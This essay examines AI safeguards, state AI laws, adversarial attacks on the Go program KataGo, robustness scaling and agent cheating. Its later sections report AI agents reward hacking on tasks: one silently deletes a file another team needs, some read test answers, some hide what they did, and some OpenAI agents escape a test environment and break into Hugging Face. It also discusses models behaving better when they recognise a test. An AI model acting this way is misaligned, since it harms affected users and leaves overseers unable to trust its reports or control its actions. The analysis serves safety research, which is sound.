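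Anthropic seems to have spent more on safeguards for the models it considered more dangerous. Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked cyberattacks. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Two months earlier, it had considered a model of this class too dangerous for general release. The safeguards therefore let it sell a product it had been holding back, a much more immediate reward than avoiding a disaster that might never happen.

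That reward existed only because Anthropic had refused to sell the model without safeguards. A rival with a lower standard could have earned the revenue sooner and avoided the expense. Anthropic now wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This may reflect concern about safety, but one would also expect it from a company whose safeguards put it at a disadvantage.

Comparing developers more directly is difficult because they test their own models on their own tasks, and Franco's study covered only Anthropic's models. For hidden instructions, a shared public contest showed large gaps between companies. Misuse needs a similar comparison that also counts false alarms, because a model that refused everything would win a contest that scored only misses.

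### Models that anyone can download

The safeguards described so far depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can run it on their own machines. The developer then can't monitor their requests, send some of them to a weaker model, or ban anyone. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. AI Frontiers reports that researchers retrained Meta's Llama 2 this way in 2023 for $200, without much loss of ability.

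Downloadable models are hard for the optimists to explain. A developer that expected serious misuse to ruin it should be especially careful about releasing weights, because it can't fix a mistake afterward. Yet companies keep publishing them. One explanation is that their models have not been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case publishing them was reasonable. Another is that developers expect to bear little of the loss from an attack, because investigators would struggle to connect it to a model running on a private computer.

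Freely available models also weaken the case for safeguards on other models. If an attacker can get the same help from a free model, blocking the request prevents almost no harm but still annoys honest customers. Anthropic made the first half of this argument when it pointed out that other models could reproduce the Amazon result. A developer's safeguards matter most for capabilities that free models lack, and that advantage shrinks as free models improve. AI Frontiers warns that a single unsafe downloadable model may be enough to enable widespread harm. If so, other publishers have less reason to protect theirs.

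Redwood Research acknowledges that its proposals don't help with downloadable models. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests stricter checks before a company releases a model's weights than before it offers access online, because a release can't be undone. It also recommends controls on physical steps, such as ordering synthetic DNA. These controls would work equally well whichever model an attacker used, but they wouldn't protect against a cyberattack.

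### What three state laws change

Three American states have passed laws that give large AI developers new duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, sets out the main differences between New York's and California's AI laws. New York requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California also requires published frameworks, allows 15 days for most incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

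Publishing its framework makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a safeguard when a rival releases a new model, because employees, journalists and regulators can compare what the company does with what it promised. But the company writes the framework itself, so it can make modest promises that are easier to keep.

Incident reports could supply some of the missing feedback, especially if regulators share what they learn with other developers. But for misuse, California's definition of an incident covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that researchers discover before anyone is hurt would not normally count. Companies would learn more from near misses, which are much more common than disasters.

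Audits can show whether a company's safeguards exist and work as it describes. In the antivirus market, independent tests help because the buyers are also the potential victims. An AI developer's customers mostly want fewer interruptions, and they may not accept more in exchange for a good audit result. Audit results are more likely to influence governments, insurers and investors, who could then impose financial costs on developers with poor safeguards.

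None of these duties requires a developer to compensate victims of misuse, so they only indirectly change the share of the harm it bears, for example by producing evidence for a lawsuit. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 18 hours. Losing Fable 5 for more than two weeks probably cost Anthropic far more than that.

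The laws do even less to prevent misuse of downloadable models. A developer can publish its framework, pass its audit and then release weights whose safeguards users remove. The developer will seldom find out how they use the model afterward, so it will have little to report.

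## Whether robustness to attackers carries over to safety

Laws and customers can push an AI developer only towards things that somebody measures, and one of the easier things to measure is how often attacks succeed. A low success rate is good, but a system that resists every current attack could still be unsafe. Somebody may invent a new attack, or the system may do harm when nobody is attacking it, for example by deleting files that other people need.

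The board game Go is a good place to look for undiscovered attacks, because the strongest Go programs face constant opposition throughout their training.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trained its neural network to predict good moves and likely winners by playing huge numbers of games against itself. It also searches ahead before each move, and it plays better when it examines more positions. Self-play might help such a program find its own weaknesses, since any mistake gives its opponent a chance to win.

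Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the network's internals. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

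Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained another attacker.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it searched 10 million positions per move.

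Training this attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. Yet its strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs it had not trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer began adding positions with these rings to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the resulting program and two defences of their own.

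For one defence, researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other defence replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer. The usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble following a ring of stones all the way round. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

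All three defences failed against attackers trained specifically to beat them. In the table, "search" means the number of positions the defending program examined before each move. About 64 positions are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Defence | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | New trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
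| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new trick in the top row got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this trick and of the latest rings to the training in February 2024. The May 2024 version still lost most of its games to a larger ring.

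The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the program usually beat every attacker it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker almost never won once the program searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker won 81% of games when the program searched fewer positions, even though it was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. To a human player, the rings look much alike and are equally easy to deal with. The program had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general pattern.

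Companies might take some comfort from the nine-round experiment, in which finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. So a defender who sees each attack soon after it appears can respond with relatively little computing, much as antivirus companies do with their updates. The defender is worse off if an attacker can practise in private on a frozen copy of the program and needs to succeed only once.

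### Why self-play missed the weakness

When KataGo plays itself, both players misjudge the same positions. If they fail to recognize that a ring of stones is in danger, neither tries to capture it, so the games provide no training signal to correct the mistake. Millions more games of the same kind would not necessarily help.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and real training covers only a tiny share of them. Wang and colleagues also found a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker. Training that only makes a program better at beating strong players can miss a weakness that a bad player exploits.

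Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation, because the transformer had the same weakness as the usual network. They did not test that explanation directly. Training a program against a varied population of opponents instead might work better.

Spam filters have faced more varied opponents than KataGo has. Thousands of spammers with different tools and budgets attack them, and none is designed to share the filter's blind spots. This suggests that the variety of a system's opponents matters at least as much as how often they attack. It also gives companies a reason to be cautious about relying on one automated attacker, particularly one built from a copy of the model it is meant to test.

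### When AI systems train other AI systems

The Go results matter for safety more generally because developers use AI systems to train and check other AI systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, calls the systems that do the training and checking "helper" systems. A common helper is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, and the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to get the highest score it can from the reward model.

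This training works like an attack on the reward model, though nobody has to intend one. If the reward model gives slightly too much credit for a confident tone, the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right, because that raises its score. A training process that searches for high scores will also find outputs that the reward model overrates, much as the Go attacker found positions that KataGo misjudged.

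FAR.AI considered the risk high for RLHF and for proposals in which AI systems debate or supervise one another, because the system in training gains directly by fooling its supervisor. It considered the risk lower when a model only imitates human examples. It worried much less about outsiders tricking a well-intentioned AI system than about a helper failing during training, because that failure could leave the main system with the wrong aims.

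The essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. It gave a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. These were subjective guesses, and "solved" meant only that nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* replied that RLHF does not need a reward model that resists every attack. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answers the language model is currently giving. If the language model starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the people rating its answers will mark the bad ones down, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive because it needs more human ratings, but it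 does not make training dangerous, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce the cost. The commenter also expected larger models to learn more from each rating.

The reply was that this might take an enormous number of corrections. Suppose that 20 features of an answer can each mislead the reward model, alone or in combination. If the model learns about each feature separately, 20 corrections may be enough, but if it needs one for every combination, that makes 2^20, or about a million. The nine rounds of Go training look like the second case, since the program kept having to learn about new rings.

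But the commenter's argument only requires the corrections to keep up with the language model while it trains, not to be complete. A stronger objection is that the raters have to recognise bad answers, which the commenter accepted as a requirement. Commercial pressure helps with mistakes that make a product obviously worse. It does much less about wrong answers that persuade both raters and customers, for the same reason that antivirus customers put up with infections they never notice.

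FAR.AI preferred to make training tolerate some failures. For example, developers can use several unrelated checks, avoid training the main system against them, and return it to an earlier version after discovering that it has exploited one. Like letting an agent draft emails but not send them, this approach doesn't depend on any single classifier being right.

### Does scale bring robustness?

The essay also called for measurements of how robustness changes as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly than capability, the gap between what a system can do and what it can do reliably will widen. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FAR.AI, reports such measurements. The researchers tested language models from two families, mostly as classifiers. The models had between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters, the adjustable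 numbers inside a network. One task was to recognise spam. The attacker added a short string of text to each message and kept changing the string until the classifier made a mistake.

Without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In one model family, the attack on film reviews fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model in that family was easier to fool than another despite being more than 50 times larger.

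Adversarial training, or training on successful attacks, worked much better. On several tasks it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, which supports the commenter's expectation, but they used more computing in total because each example required more of it.

Howe and colleagues then asked what happens when both sides spend more. Write D for the computing that the defender spends on adversarial training and A for what the attacker must spend on a message to keep succeeding 2% of the time. For each size of model, the results roughly follow:

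A = kD^b

The exponent b was below 1 for every model, so when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. If b were 0.5, for instance, using 100 times as much compute for training would mean attacks needed only 10 times as much. But k was higher for larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

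Even an exponent below 1 may be good enough for a commercial defender, who pays for training once while the attacker pays for every message. Suppose that raising the training budget from $10,000 to $1 million raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $10 a message. A spammer who sends a million messages would then spend an extra $9 million, against the defender's extra $990,000. This would make most spam unprofitable, but it would not stop an attacker who needs only one success or who finds one string of text that works on every message.

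The protection also depended on where the attacker put the text. The models had trained against text at the end of a message. When the attacker moved it to 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but the smaller ones lost much of theirs. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably robust. So even on one task, robustness to one attack did not fully carry over to a slightly different one.

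The models in this study are small by current standards, and most of the tests had them classify text, not act as agents. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for jailbreaks. Across three sizes of one model family, the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of attack.

### Problems that are harder to score

Measuring robustness was fairly simple when researchers worked on image classifiers. They might let an attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255, then count how often the classifier got the picture wrong. After a decade of work, defending against such attacks is still a largely unsolved problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made matters worse, and warn that another decade of work may produce little real progress.

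An attacker can send a language model any text, so there is no natural limit like the 8 steps. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes and attackers can fool it too. A developer could use the same judge as its safeguard and block every answer that the judge labels harmful. Its product would then get a perfect score even if it still gave harmful answers that the judge missed.

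Outsiders also struggle to compare results over time, because companies change their models and filters without announcing it. If an attack stops working, the model may have become more robust in general, or the company may have blocked only that attack.

Rando and colleagues' claim that people still found better attacks than automated methods did is now out of date, since by 2026 both OpenAI and Gray Swan had trained models that were highly effective at attacking. The paper also acknowledges that hidden-instruction attacks are easier to score than jailbreaks, because a tester can check whether the agent took the requested action, such as sending an email.

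Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has hardly improved. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break and 11.4% of the time against the easiest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That difference is very valuable to a business worried about routine fraud, but a rate of 0.3% may do little to reassure a developer worried about one person with a biological weapon, since that person can try several hundred times.

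### Scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and tests of general ability, and found that many safety scores correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only trained a bigger model.

Such a score might still measure a real benefit. If more capable models give fewer dangerous wrong answers about medicine, patients are better off. But that improvement would have come anyway as models became more capable, so it is weak evidence that the company has put any effort into safety or that safety is keeping pace with the risks of greater capability.

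Resistance to hidden instructions does fairly well by this standard, since ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in resistance in Gray Swan's March contest. But *Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a low correlation too. Two qualities that are each unrelated to ability may also be unrelated to each other, so a model that resists attackers could still behave badly when no one is attacking it.

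### Cheating when nobody is attacking

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its tests of many models in one place. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score, or appears to finish, without doing the job properly. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. Without any instruction planted by an attacker, it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

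Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

The same two companies did well in the March contest on hidden instructions, which might suggest that robustness and good conduct go together. Three recent models also fit this pattern on jailbreaks. The table shows how often a single attempt got each model to help with a chemical or biological weapon, and each model's cheating rate.

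| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Even if cheating and jailbreaks were unrelated, ranking three models on each would give the same order one time in six. Two of the models also come from the same company, and a company that works hard on one safety problem probably works hard on others. In that case the scores would rise together even if training against one problem did nothing to reduce the other.

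Results for Google's smaller models suggest that a model can be fairly good at ignoring instructions hidden by attackers and still cheat on its own user's tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among Anthropic's rivals in the September test of hidden instructions. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest reported cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The two versions may differ, so this is not a strict comparison, but the conclusion holds unless the new version was far easier to attack than the old one.

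Opus 5.5's robustness to attackers also didn't carry over to safety. It resisted hidden instructions well but was the least likely of the models compared to refuse malicious users. This makes sense, because training a model to follow its user and ignore everyone else doesn't teach it to refuse a harmful user.

Other tests suggest that cheating is common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Some models searched the internet for answers, and others attacked unrelated systems. According to CyberScoop, the institute's researchers found that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and they suspected that training methods caused the cheating. When users challenged the models about breaking rules, fewer than half said that it was wrong.

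Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on a small task is a warning about more serious settings. The best support for this comes from Anthropic research published in August 2026. According to InternetUA, it found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. In a serious case in July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

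*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something. The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

FAR.AI's argument about helpers also applies to cheating. A program that scores an agent's work is a helper, and an agent that tampers with it is exploiting it in the way FAR.AI feared. The commenter's reply applies too, because a developer can penalise the tampering and train again. The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this can succeed, though it depends on whoever checks the work noticing the tampering.

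### Recognising a test

Training against attackers could conceivably make this checking less reliable. An agent that resists deception has to notice when something about its situation is false. In one family of attacks in the March contest, for example, attackers told agents that they were inside a simulation. An agent could learn to resist these attacks by looking for signs of whether its surroundings are real, and it might be able to recognize a safety test from the same signs.

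An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose that an agent cheats on 1% of tasks when it recognises a test and on 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises a share d of its tests, its measured cheating rate is:

d × 1% + (1 − d) × 20%

If the agent recognises 80% of its tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 4.8%. If it recognises 95%, they will measure about 2%. The measured rate will have fallen by more than half, but the agent will still cheat 20% of the time on real work.

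Kouremetis (2026) measured how agents respond to signs that somebody is checking. *Every Model Cheats* gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions and examined each of the 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files.

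The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings than without them. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own software, much as fraudsters switch to payments that a new rule does not cover.

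The fall to 8.5% has two possible explanations. The models may have behaved better because they expected someone to catch them. If so, they might cheat more in ordinary work. Or the stricter instructions may have made clear what the user wanted. Looking up an answer is often a sensible way to do a task, and a model might not realise that a puzzle forbids it. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could give one group of models the list of forbidden methods and another group the same list with a warning that someone will check.

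The evidence that models recognise tests doesn't show that they always behave better in them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, so they had presumably worked out that they were taking one. Models have also found a test's own files and cheated by reading the answers in them. Recognising a test makes a model's safety score misleadingly good only if the model hides its bad behaviour during the test.

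A model can also resist hidden instructions without detecting that a scenario is staged. When an email from a stranger tells an agent to forward a month of messages, the agent should ignore it because the user didn't ask for it, whether the email is real or part of an exercise. A developer can check whether a model has learned whose instructions to follow or how to spot mock-ups by running the same attack in a crude mock-up and in a convincing copy of a customer's office. A model that has learned whose instructions to follow should do about equally well in both, while one that has learned to spot mock-ups will do worse in the convincing copy, which is closer to the conditions in which customers will use it.
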